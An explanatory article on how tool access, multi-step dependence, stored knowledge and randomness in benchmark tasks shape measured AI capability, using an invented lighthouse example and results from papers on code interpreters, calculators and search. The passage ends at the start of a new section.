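# How tool use, multi-step structure, stored knowledge and randomness in benchmark tasks affect measured AI capability

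## What a benchmark score measures

An AI benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks, a rule for marking the results, and a number that sums up the marks. Most benchmarks today test large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one small chunk (a "token") at a time. They can use this skill to answer questions, write software or operate other programs. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress. Regulators also rely on benchmarks, and the EU's AI Act refers to them in several key provisions, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*.

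A benchmark score depends on both the model and the test set-up. Four features of the set-up can change the score a lot: which tools the model may use, how many steps depend on one another, how much the model must already know, and how much chance can affect the result.

### The parts of a benchmark

Each question in a benchmark is called an *item*. An invented example is "What was the date 10,000 days after the Tarn Skerry lighthouse first shone?" This imaginary lighthouse first shone on 14 March 1881, so the answer is 31 July 1908. Anyone who wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year gets a date one day too early. A benchmark might hold a thousand such items, each about a different lighthouse.

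A benchmark's items are a sample from a larger set that its makers could have used, and their choice affects what can be inferred from a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can solve problems with large numbers.

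The *conditions* are everything the evaluator settles before the model starts: the wording of the instructions, the tools, the limits on time and length, and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Two people who run the same benchmark often choose different conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compared four code libraries that evaluators use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The libraries all worded their instructions differently, only two told the model to think step by step, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. These differences had little effect in this case. One model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, but repeated runs of a single setting varied about as much.

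The *grader* is the procedure that decides whether a result counts as correct. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on exact matching, where the answer must agree with a stored key. Exact matching would suit the lighthouse question. For software, the grader usually runs the program against a set of tests. For an essay, a second language model may mark the text against a list of criteria. Graders can also check what a model did instead of what it wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test in which the model may say it booked the flight, but the grader checks whether a reservation exists in the database. The same guide reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's written policy and got the simulated customer a better result than the test's makers had planned for,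 but the grader marked it as a failure.

Finally, an *aggregate* combines many marks into one number. The usual one is pass@1, the average success rate on a single try. A model with a pass@1 of 50% succeeds on half the items at the first attempt. Other aggregates count an item as solved if any of several tries succeeds, or only if all of them do, and can give a very different number for the same behavior.

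### Performance and capability

*Measured performance* is the score a model gets under one stated set of conditions. *Capability* is what the model can do under the best conditions reasonably available to it. Evaluators can't measure capability directly, so they infer it from performance, and their estimate can be too high or too low.

Poor test conditions can hide a skill. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but might still fail to do so in a badly lit room. Cognitive scientists call the skill competence and its display on a given occasion performance, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Language models can also have a competence that their performance doesn't show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a model that could not answer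 a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format, although the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers showed the relevant competence.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and credit someone with a skill they didn't use. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has already seen them all with their labels attached, because the forgeries in this batch happen to be the most battered, or by luck. For a model, the equivalent of seeing the labels is contamination, in which the test's answers reach the model through its training data or through a search during the test. If that has happened, a correct date for Tarn Skerry is not evidence that the model can count days.

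Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, put the problem as an equation. Most evaluators, they argue, take over without saying so a model from early twentieth-century psychology, in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error. Because the error averages out to zero, enough repetition brings the observed score close to the true one. For AI systems they propose something longer:

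φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result on item *i* and θᵢ is the underlying ability on that item. The term s(xᵢ) is the shift due to the item's wording, r(h) is the shift due to settings such as temperature, and g(c) is the shift due to the surrounding context, which would include access to tools. Only εᵢ is random noise, so averaging over repeated runs reduces it but not the three shifts. A thousand runs without a calculator give a precise estimate of how the model does without one, but that estimate still includes the shift from not having a calculator.

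*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform at its best. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists the common methods: better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and software that leads the model through repeated attempts. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computation would have. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score with a basic set-up and its score with the best known set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the evaluators elicited the behavior.

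The right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an intergovernmental network whose members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. Evaluators should hold a prompt fixed if they want to know whether it suits one model better than another, but adapt it to the model if they want to know what that model is capable of. They should adapt it using different items from the ones behind the final score, because otherwise the prompt may fit those items and little else.

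Even a well-elicited score may measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues describe GSM8K as a benchmark meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, with short grade-school word problems as the task and exact matching as the metric. If 72% of a model's answers match the key, concluding that the model reasons well about mathematics is an interpretation of that observation, and validity depends on how well the evidence supports it.

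### Four features of a task

**Tools.** A tool is an outside program that the model can call during a task, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter. The model itself only ever produces text. The software around it, called a *scaffold* or harness, turns some of that text into action, in a cycle known as the agent loop:

1. The scaffold places the question in the model's context (the text the model can read at that moment), along with a description of each tool and the format for calling it.
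2. The model writes a call, for example a search for "Tarn Skerry lighthouse history".
3. The scaffold recognizes the call, pauses the model and runs the search program.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the context.
5. The model continues from this longer text. It may write another call, perhaps asking a date calculator to add 10,000 days to 14 March 1881, or it may give its answer. The loop ends with the answer, or when the model reaches a limit on steps, time or length.

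A model with a tool can therefore fail in new ways. It may never call the tool, write the call in the wrong format, search for the wrong thing, or misread a correct result. The loop also makes it less clear what is being tested. According to Anthropic's guide, evaluating an agent, which is a model running in such a loop, means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Harding and Sharadin prefer to count only the core network as the model and treat everything else as background conditions. But they admit that this is largely a convention and that a sufficiently complex scaffold effectively makes a new model.

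**Dependent steps.** A ten-step task can contain the same work as ten separate questions, but each step uses the result of the one before, so a wrong date at step two spoils steps three to ten. If the grader checks only the final result, a model that makes one mistake gets the same score as a model that makes ten.

**Stored knowledge** is what a model can produce from its trained weights (the numbers adjusted during training) without looking anything up. A *closed-book test* doesn't allow lookups. Reasoning can complete a calculation, but it can't supply a missing fact. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never come across the term "appeal to ignorance" can't work it out from the question.

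Calculations are different because a model can make them easier by writing out a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning set down as text before the answer. Nwadike and colleagues explain that this works because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but can read back an intermediate result it has written and build on it. For Tarn Skerry it might write that 27 years bring the count to 14 March 1908, that those years contain six leap days, and that this makes 9,861 days with 139 still to go. Chain of thought can do some of a calculator's work, but it is not a tool because it uses no outside program.

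**Determinism.** People use this word for three different things, and a task can have any of them without the others.

- *The task has one exact correct answer or end state.* The lighthouse question does. "Write a short history of the lighthouse" does not.
- *The environment always responds in the same way.* A calculator returns the same sum every time. A live search engine may not, since pages change and sites go down. Some benchmarks use a second language model to play a customer, and that customer can phrase a complaint differently on each run.
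- *The model gives the same output on every run.* Usually it does not, because it picks tokens partly at random. Turning the temperature down to zero removes that randomness, but NAAIMES warns that outputs still vary, for instance because of how a provider's computers group together requests from different users.

With live search, the Tarn Skerry question is deterministic only in that it has one correct answer. This makes it easy to grade but doesn't make the score repeatable.

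### One question under four conditions

Suppose a model has stored the right starting date for 30% of the thousand lighthouses, and with a search engine it gets the right date for 90%. Given the right date, it counts the days correctly 80% of the time on its own and 98% of the time with a date calculator. Assume these chances are independent, so that the model is no better at counting for the lighthouses it knows. All the figures are invented.

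| Condition | What has to go right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | recall (30%), counting unaided (80%) | 24% |
| With a date calculator | recall (30%), counting with the tool (98%) | 29% |
| With search | finding the date (90%), counting unaided (80%) | 72% |
| With both tools | finding the date (90%), counting with the tool (98%) | 88% |
| As one link in a ten-step task, both tools | ten steps of equal difficulty (88% each) | 28% |

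Multiplication applies because the question requires two things at once. Jo and Wilson describe this kind of item with an idea from educational testing, the "AND gate", in which success requires every listed skill. A tool changes the list. Search, for example, replaces "has stored the date" with "can find the date", which is a different skill.

The closed-book version mostly tests lighthouse trivia, though someone might well publish it as a test of reasoning about dates. Perfect counting would raise the score only from 24% to 30%, while doubling the number of stored dates would double it to 48%. With search, the model loses 28 points, 18 from miscounting and only 10 from missing dates, so the open-book test measures reasoning better, even though it looks easier and less pure.

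The calculator's value also depends on what else the model has. It adds 5 points when the model must rely on memory and 16 when the model can search, because exact arithmetic doesn't help when the model lacks the dates it needs for the calculation. An experimenter who tested the calculator only without search would conclude that it hardly matters. The equation above, at least in its simple form, doesn't account for this interaction because it adds a separate shift for each condition.

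The model scores 28% on the ten-step task, almost the same as on the single question with a calculator and no search, but for a very different reason. With only the calculator, it fails because it lacks most of the facts. In the ten-step task, it gets each step right 88% of the time but must get all ten right. Repeating the tests would help to distinguish these causes. A date that the model has not stored will usually still be missing on the next run, so with only the calculator it would fail on largely the same lighthouses again. In the ten-step task, it would fail on different items in a second run, to the extent that its slips are due to chance.

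## How tools let a model solve more problems

In the lighthouse example, a date calculator raised the score by making the counting more reliable, and a search engine raised it by supplying dates the model had not stored. Most research on why tools help studies a more general tool, the code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes and returns what they print. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) credits the idea of reasoning through programs to two 2023 papers, one by Wenhu Chen and colleagues and one by Luyu Gao and colleagues.

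A code interpreter can raise a model's score in four ways. It computes exactly, saves the model from writing out every step, stores intermediate results, and returns error messages that the model can use to correct its code.

### Four ways a tool can help

The simplest use of a tool is exact computation. A language model multiplies two long numbers by predicting digits, any of which may be wrong, while a calculator follows a fixed procedure without error. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 82.4% of multiplication problems right unaided and 98.2% with a calculator.

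A program can also do in a few lines what would otherwise take many separate steps. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on product tasks, one block of code could replace a long series of tool calls with no loss of accuracy. *OpenGCUA* (2026) compared ways for a model to operate a computer. Models that wrote programs scored 15.5 to 33.6 points higher than models that sent batches of clicks and keystrokes, and needed 55% to 63% fewer steps. Part of that gain came from the command line, which only the programs could use. But one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gained 7.4 points from writing programs even when the batches could use the command line too. Unlike a batch, whose actions are fixed in advance, a program can use the result of one action to select the next, so it can loop, branch and retry without going back to the model.

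Outside storage matters because a model's only working memory is its context. Many code interpreters keep their variables between calls, as *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes, so the model can extend an earlier calculation instead of starting again. State space models, an alternative to the transformer design behind most large language models, need outside storage for some tasks because their own memory has a fixed size, however long the text gets. That memory has a finite number of states, so it can't produce every answer to a task whose number of possible answers grows without limit, such as adding longer and longer numbers. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) proved that neither chain of thought nor a single tool call removes this limit, but that repeated calls to an outside memory can. They trained a state space model called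 Mamba to add numbers of up to five digits using an outside memory, and it could then add 1,000-digit numbers. The proof doesn't cover transformers, whose memory grows with the text.

The model also has to understand what the tool has stored. *TopoBench* (2026) tested this on 50 hard Bridges puzzles, in which the player links islands on a grid. With no tools, the model solved 40%. Tools that recorded its moves and drew the board raised the share of valid boards from 50% to 96%, but lowered the share of puzzles solved to 26%. Adding a tool that summarized the state of the puzzle as numbers raised the share solved to 42%, and adding three more for querying the constraints raised it to 50%. With 50 puzzles, each puzzle counts for two percentage points, so only the larger changes mean much.

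Feedback gives a model a chance to fix its mistakes. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a small model with 3 billion parameters wrote programs and revised them after seeing the results of running them. Its score rose from 46.7% to 57.3% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and from 59.9% to 67.0% on MBPP, another set. Some of that gain might have come from having a second try rather than from the feedback. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) partly tests this on 15 hard coding tasks. When a second copy of the model reviewed the code only by reading it, 13 tasks succeeded. When the reviewer also saw the errors from running the code, 14 did. One task in a single run is not a meaningful difference in accuracy, but the version with execution used about 2,600 tokens per task, compared with 7,100 for the version without it.

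Extra feedback from running code helps only agents that can use it. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested agents on problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, two deliberately awkward programming languages, and let them run their code up to 3, 5, 15 or 30 times, or without limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both languages as the limit rose, but agents that solved almost nothing with three runs still solved almost nothing with many more.

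### A proof that tools add something

These experiments leave open whether a tool lets a model reach solutions it could never reach using text alone. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) offers a formal proof that it does.

Their starting point is a theory about reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers. On this theory, training can make a model more likely to write solutions that it could already write, but can't give it new ones. Lin and Xu argue that a tool removes this limit. Their proof needs two definitions. Let *x* be the question and *y* a *trajectory*, meaning everything the model writes on the way to its answer plus everything the tools return. For a model that produces *y* with probability p(y|x):

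- The *support* is the set of trajectories the model can produce at all: supp(p) = {y : p(y|x) > 0}.
- The *empirical support* is the set it produces with at least some chosen probability ε: supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ ε}.

A language model usually gives even absurd strings a tiny probability, so plain support is not very informative about real models. Empirical support excludes outputs that are too rare to matter, meaning those with probability below a threshold ε. The theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, a text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of the same model's empirical support with a tool.

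1. *Inclusion.* The model with the tool can write anything the text-only model can, because it can simply never call the tool.
2. *Strictness.* Some problems require the output of a random oracle, an imaginary box that answers each new input with *m* random bits and always repeats its answer for the same input. A model with access to the box can ask it. A text-only model has to guess, and guesses right with probability 2^−m.

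If y* is a solution that contains the oracle's output, the two probabilities are therefore related like this:

q(y*|x) = p(y*|x) × 2^−m

Here p is the model with the tool and q is the model without it. If *m* is 20 and p writes y* half the time, q writes it about once in two million attempts. For any ε between those two probabilities, y* is in p's empirical support but not in q's.

Lin and Xu's proof that tools strictly expand what a model can do is valid, but it relies on the model lacking information. A random oracle's outputs follow no rule, so the model can't work them out by reasoning. In that respect the oracle is more like a search engine than a calculator, and Lin and Xu extend the argument to search in an appendix. A code interpreter usually computes things the model could in principle work out in text, given enough time and no mistakes. This is true even of SHA-256, which cryptographers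 treat as if it were a random oracle, because its algorithm is published.

The inclusion part of the theorem has a gap. The model can always choose not to call the tool, which is enough to prove inclusion for plain support, but the theorem is about empirical support, which depends on how often the model writes each solution. Suppose a model without a tool writes a certain text-only solution on 6% of its attempts. When it has a tool, it calls the tool half the time and writes that solution on only 3% of attempts. If ε is 5%, the solution is no longer in the empirical support.

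The theorem may still be true, since it needs only one threshold and one family of problems. But it doesn't rule out that offering a tool can hurt performance, and sometimes offering one does. On *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of questions for agents that run a geochemistry simulator, GPT-5.2 with tools failed 43.6% of the items it had answered correctly without them.

### What fits in the budget

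A second theorem deals with computation that a model could do in text but can't afford to. Lin and Xu give the example of checking every number up to 10 million. In code, this takes a loop of two lines:

`for i in range(N):`
`    check(i)`

A loop that runs a check for every number from 1 to N takes a few dozen tokens to write, whether N is ten or ten million, apart from the extra digits in N itself. In prose, the model has to write "for n = 1, I perform the check", then the same for 2, and so on, so the number of tokens grows in proportion to N. The same difference appears when a model searches a network or solves a large system of equations.

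To make this precise, they group trajectories by method. Two trajectories belong to the same class, written [y], if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm, so a loop in code and the same loop in prose count as one strategy. The cost of a trajectory is all the tokens in it, including the prompt and whatever passes to and from the tools. A strategy is in the *feasible support* of a model M under a budget of B tokens if the model can carry it out in at least one way that fits:

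[y] ∈ supp_B(M) if some y′ in [y] has M(y′|x) > 0 and cost(y′) ≤ B

Correctly stated, the theorem is that for any token budget, once the problem is large enough, the feasible support of the text-only model lies strictly inside that of the model with the tool. The printed version reverses the order of the conditions, so that a single problem size would have to be too large for every budget. No such size exists. For example, if each check takes ten tokens of prose, 10 million checks take 100 million tokens, and a budget of 200 million is enough. The proof uses the correct order, starting with a budget and then finding a problem size that exceeds it.

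That version is the useful one because evaluators set the token budget before the test starts. In their experiments, Lin and Xu allowed 16,384 tokens per response. If checking each number takes ten tokens, a text-only model would run out of tokens after about 1,600 numbers.

The input also has to be short. One of their examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a numerical library solves in a single call. But the system has a million coefficients, and including them in the prompt may by itself exceed the budget. The tool helps when the data are in a file or can be computed from a formula. Tool descriptions also take up room in the prompt, so a text solution that barely fits without them may not fit with them.

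Token counts are an imperfect measure of how much computation a run uses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a measure that also counts the work of reprocessing the context after a tool call, and it predicted waiting times much better than token counts did. Runs that used more computation by this measure also tended to be less accurate, so even when a tool makes a solution practical, not every extra call is worthwhile.

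### Does the gap close with more tries?

If a tool only makes a model more reliable, a text-only model should catch up given enough tries, because it will sometimes succeed by luck. Lin and Xu tested this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to use a Python interpreter, and compared it with the original model working in text. The benchmarks were two years of the AIME mathematics competition and Omni-MATH-512, which takes from a larger collection the 512 hardest problems that a program could grade reliably.

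| Benchmark | One try, text | One try, code | 256 tries, text | 256 tries, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The gap narrowed on AIME but only fell from 15 points to 14 on Omni-MATH-512. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and by 256 tries the difference was two problems in one year and three in the other, so Omni-MATH-512 is the better evidence. On that benchmark, about 79 problems (15.4%) became solvable with code and about 9 (1.8%) stopped being solvable.

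The comparison is flawed because the model with code had extra training and the text-only model did not, so the gap could reflect the training as well as the tool. Lin and Xu point to earlier work in which reinforcement learning on text alone raised the score for a single try but not for hundreds of tries. This makes training an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, but a direct test would compare two models with the same amount of training. Lin and Xu trained a text-only model in the same way but did not use it for this comparison. The text-only scores were also still rising at 256 tries, so the model might have solved some of the "unsolvable" problems with more tries.

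Code also helped on problems that don't obviously call for a program. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far each problem could be solved by standard computation. The model with code led by the most on the most computational problems, but it still led by about 9 points at 256 tries on the most abstract ones. In one geometry problem, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon fits inside a circle. It reduced the geometry to an equation and then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs. It also used code to try out guesses before committing to an argument. A grader that checks only the final answer gives a numerical search like this the same mark as a proof.

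Some problems need several tool calls in a row, and extra tries may not make up for having too few calls. To name the nationality of a film's director, a model that doesn't know the film must first look up the director and then search for that person. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies both the number of tries and the number of tool calls allowed in each. Out of 100 questions of this kind, reinforcement learning with a search tool let a model solve five new ones and lost it one, a small change. On mathematics problems with no tool, the same training gained three problems and lost three. The paper also assumes that allowing more calls can never lower the score, since the model can leave them unused. This assumption was also a problem for the inclusion argument.

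*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports that tools did not consistently enlarge the set of problems solved by agents that work with images.

### Writing a program and running it

A code interpreter changes two things at once. The model writes its method down as a program, which may help it think clearly, and then a computer runs the program. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, separated the two with an artificial task that needs a great deal of simple computation. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.)

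The model has to reconstruct a hidden rule that turns a row of bits (zeros and ones) into a single output bit. The rule is a list of terms, each with its own switch bit and three bits from a shared set of twelve. A term equals 1 only if all four of its bits are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise.

At depth *g*, the model receives the first *g* terms and 32 example rows with their outputs. In these rows the next term's switch is on and all later switches are off. The model has to name the three shared bits in the next term, which it can do as follows:

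1. For each row, count how many of the known terms equal 1.
2. If the count is odd, flip the row's output. This removes the effect of the known terms and leaves the value of the unknown one.
3. Take the rows where the unknown term equals 1. Its three bits must be 1 in all of them, so rule out every bit that is 0 in any of them.

There are 220 ways to choose three bits from twelve, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time. Greater depth adds more terms to track but requires no new idea. About half the switches are on in a typical row, so the 32 rows contain roughly 2,000 active terms at depth 127 and 4,000 at depth 255. A single error can make a row's value wrong.

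Koplow and colleagues gave the task to two leading models from 2026, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with and without code execution.

| Depth | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

At depth 255, Sol scored 88% with code and 1% without, even if four more attempts with code that ended in server errors are counted as failures. An evaluator who tested only Sol, and only at depth 15, would have concluded that code made no difference. Smaller Qwen3 models failed at lower depths, and without code they were close to guessing by depth 31. With code, the versions trained to reason at length kept their accuracy high. Code also helped the other versions, but their accuracy still fell with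 depth.

To test whether success depended on running the program, Koplow and colleagues ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a set-up to see what it contributed. They took cases where a small Qwen3 model had solved the step at depth 31 with code. They kept the whole exchange in its context, including the working program and its output, and gave it new examples for the next step, but told it that it could no longer run code. The model could make one prediction and revise it up to three times. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.2% at first and 0% by the last revision, while the 30-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.4%. Neither did better than guessing.

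So a correct program and several chances to reconsider did not help the models here without a computer to run the program. They would have had to trace it by hand through hundreds of active terms. Koplow and colleagues ran this ablation only on the two small models, so a stronger model might get further by hand at the same depth.

When a task needs less computation, written instructions can come closer to matching the results of running a program. *VisualCoding* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro programs for answering questions about images. On one benchmark, running the programs directly scored 76.3%, while giving them to the model as written instructions scored 69.4%. On a harder benchmark, the scores were 47.1% and 44.4%. Running the programs still helped, but far less than in the bit task. When the model itself decided when to call the programs and whether to accept their results, it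 scored in between, at 73.2% and 44.9%.

Koplow and colleagues also found signs that feedback helps. At depth 127, the larger Qwen3 model often needed to run its code only once, but the smaller one needed several rounds of running and repairing it. At depth 31, total token use with code was at most about 35% higher than without it, and the larger model often used fewer tokens with code, so longer output does not by itself explain the gain in accuracy.

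The task is close to ideal for a code interpreter, and few other benchmarks suit one as well, because a short program can do all the work that grows with depth.

### Matching the tool to the task

*BeyondBench* compares several tools on the same problems. Its 44 tasks range from arithmetic to hard puzzles, and a program generates new problems for each test. Srivastava and colleagues ran nine models under five conditions: no tools, a calculator, a Python interpreter, web search, and all three together. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5 scored 50.3% with no tools, 58.4% with the calculator, 67.2% with code, 50.8% with search, and 71.8% with everything. The averages hide large differences between tasks, as these results for GPT-5 show:

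| Task | No tools | Calculator | Code | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 82.4% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 82.6% |
| Geometric sequences | 54.2% | 78.4% | 76.8% | 54.4% |
| Sorting | 87.2% | 87.4% | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| Cryptarithmetic | 45.6% | 58.2% | 69.8% | 45.8% |
| Logic grids | 31.2% | 31.8% | 58.4% | 31.4% |
| Sudoku | 12.3% | 12.8% | 67.2% | 12.4% |

The calculator did as well as code where arithmetic was the main difficulty. It was almost useless for sorting and Sudoku, where the model has to keep track of many items or search through possibilities. On cryptarithmetic puzzles, in which letters stand for digits in a sum, the model needs both arithmetic and search, and the calculator helped about half as much as code. The model still has to write a correct program, and even with code GPT-5 failed on a third of the Sudokus, which such a program can solve.

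Web search added almost nothing on problems that a program had just generated, because nobody had published the answers. On older benchmarks with fixed questions, search raised GPT-5's scores by 16 to 17 points, including from 72.1% to 89.3% on AIME 2024. Srivastava and colleagues attribute these gains to answers the model could find online, which would make the gains a result of contamination.

The pattern in these results is more reliable than the exact sizes of the gains. GPT-5's scores without tools on the ten hardest tasks average about 38%, but the reported score for the group is 50.3%, so the gain from code is either 17 points or about 30, depending on which figures one uses. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, rose from 58% to 96% on the easy tasks with all the tools, but only to 72% with the best single tool. It also rose from 52% to 96% when Srivastava and colleagues let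 it reason for longer, so the result with all the tools may include the effect of extra reasoning.

The benefit also depends on the model. On the hardest tasks, code added 17 points for GPT-5 but only 8 for Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model. Tool calls succeeded 94% of the time for GPT-5, 81% for Qwen2.5-72B, and 41% for a 3-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family.

The ranking of the tools can reverse for a different kind of mathematics. *IMProofBench* (2025) tests research-level problems, where a relevant theorem may be more useful than a calculation. Web search improved GPT-5's results on these problems by up to 8.4%, while the code interpreter made them 10% worse.

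## How tools can lower a score

Offering a model a tool can lower its score, even though the model can choose not to call it. The longer prompt, the extra decisions and the tool's output can each cause mistakes that the model would not make without the tool.

### Splitting the loss into parts

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models a calculator for grade-school arithmetic, and all three did worse. They tested the models on 500 word problems from GSM8K, each in its original form and in four versions with extra sentences meant to distract. One problem asks how many clips Natalia sold in April and May. The extra sentences might give background on clip sales, describe what somebody else sold, rephrase the problem's facts, or add vague rumors about Natalia.

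To find out where the loss came from, they ran the same problems under four conditions, each of which adds one element to the one before:

1. *Chain of thought.* The model reasons in text and has no tool.
2. *Call format.* The model must follow the strict prompt format used for tool calls, but still has no tool.
3. *Dummy tool.* The model can call a calculator, but the calls return nothing useful.
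4. *Working tool.* The calculator works.

The difference between each score and the previous one gives the effect of the added element:

Δ_format = Acc(call format) − Acc(chain of thought)
Δ_protocol = Acc(dummy tool) − Acc(call format)
Δ_results = Acc(working tool) − Acc(dummy tool)

Together they make up the whole gap:

Acc(working tool) − Acc(chain of thought) = Δ_format + Δ_protocol + Δ_results

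Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three models, scored 85.44%, 84.84%, 30.64% and 52.08% under the four conditions. The call format therefore lowered its score by 0.60 points and the calling protocol lowered it by another 54.20. Real results from the calculator raised it by 21.44, leaving a net loss of 33.36 points.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different passages. This time the models had the calculator plus tools for searching and reading sentences and for comparing values.

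| Benchmark | Model | Format | Protocol | Results | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

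The losses on HotpotQA are much smaller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one bad step ruins an arithmetic problem, whereas a model can often recover from a poor search by using partial evidence or stored knowledge. Qwen3-4B's failures fit this explanation. Of the arithmetic problems it got wrong with the working calculator, it had solved 79% by chain of thought. On HotpotQA the figure was 23%, so most of its failures there were on questions it got wrong both ways.

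The most common failure in arithmetic was stopping before completing enough calculations to reach the answer, which accounted for 58% of Qwen3-4B's failures and 70% of Qwen3-32B's. To reduce this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when a model was about to stop too soon and send it back for another calculation. On new problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64% to 69.12%, and to 74.88% when the model also had to reason in words before calling the calculator again. The same methods raised Qwen3-32B's score by only about 4 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by less than 1, so stopping early can't fully explain the failures.

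### Problems with the dummy tool

The formula is true by definition, because the two middle scores cancel out. It would still hold if Zhang and colleagues had chosen two quite different middle conditions, so its estimate of the score lost to the "protocol" is reliable only if the dummy tool is a fair stand-in for the protocol.

The dummy calculator is probably not a fair test of the protocol, because the prompt told the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and compute nothing in its head. A model that obeys and gets nothing useful back has no permitted way to finish the problem. The score of 30.64% may therefore reflect the harm from a broken calculator more than the harm from having to call one. If a fairer dummy had scored 50%, the loss from the protocol would be 34.84 points instead of 54.20, and the gain from real results would be 2.08 instead of 21.44. The net loss would still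 be 33.36.

A dummy tool can be harmless when the model doesn't depend on it. In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, on questions about images. They offered it working search and code tools, plus a planning tool that only returned a placeholder. Its score was 5.5 points higher than with the working tools alone on one benchmark, 1.4 points higher on another, and 0.7 points lower on a third.

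Another of Zhang and colleagues' tests also suggests that calling a tool does not in itself lower scores much. When they rigged the calculator to return the correct final answer to any call, Qwen3-4B scored 89.20%, better than with chain of thought, so its main difficulty had been getting the right calculation done. GPT-4.1-mini, by contrast, still failed 18% of the problems with the rigged calculator, about twice as many as with no tool, so it often didn't use the correct answer when one was available.

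The net loss is harder to dismiss, but the tool may not be the only cause. The chain-of-thought prompt called for written steps before the answer, while the tool prompt called for the answer first and a brief explanation after it. The models with a calculator may therefore have lost some of the benefit of reasoning in text, which would explain why Qwen3-4B gained nearly 6 points when it had to reason in text between tool calls.

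The distracting sentences contributed less to the loss than the paper's framing suggests. Qwen3-4B fell from 91.0% to 51.2% on the original problems, which had no added sentences, and this was a larger drop than its average across all five versions.

### Paying for help the model didn't need

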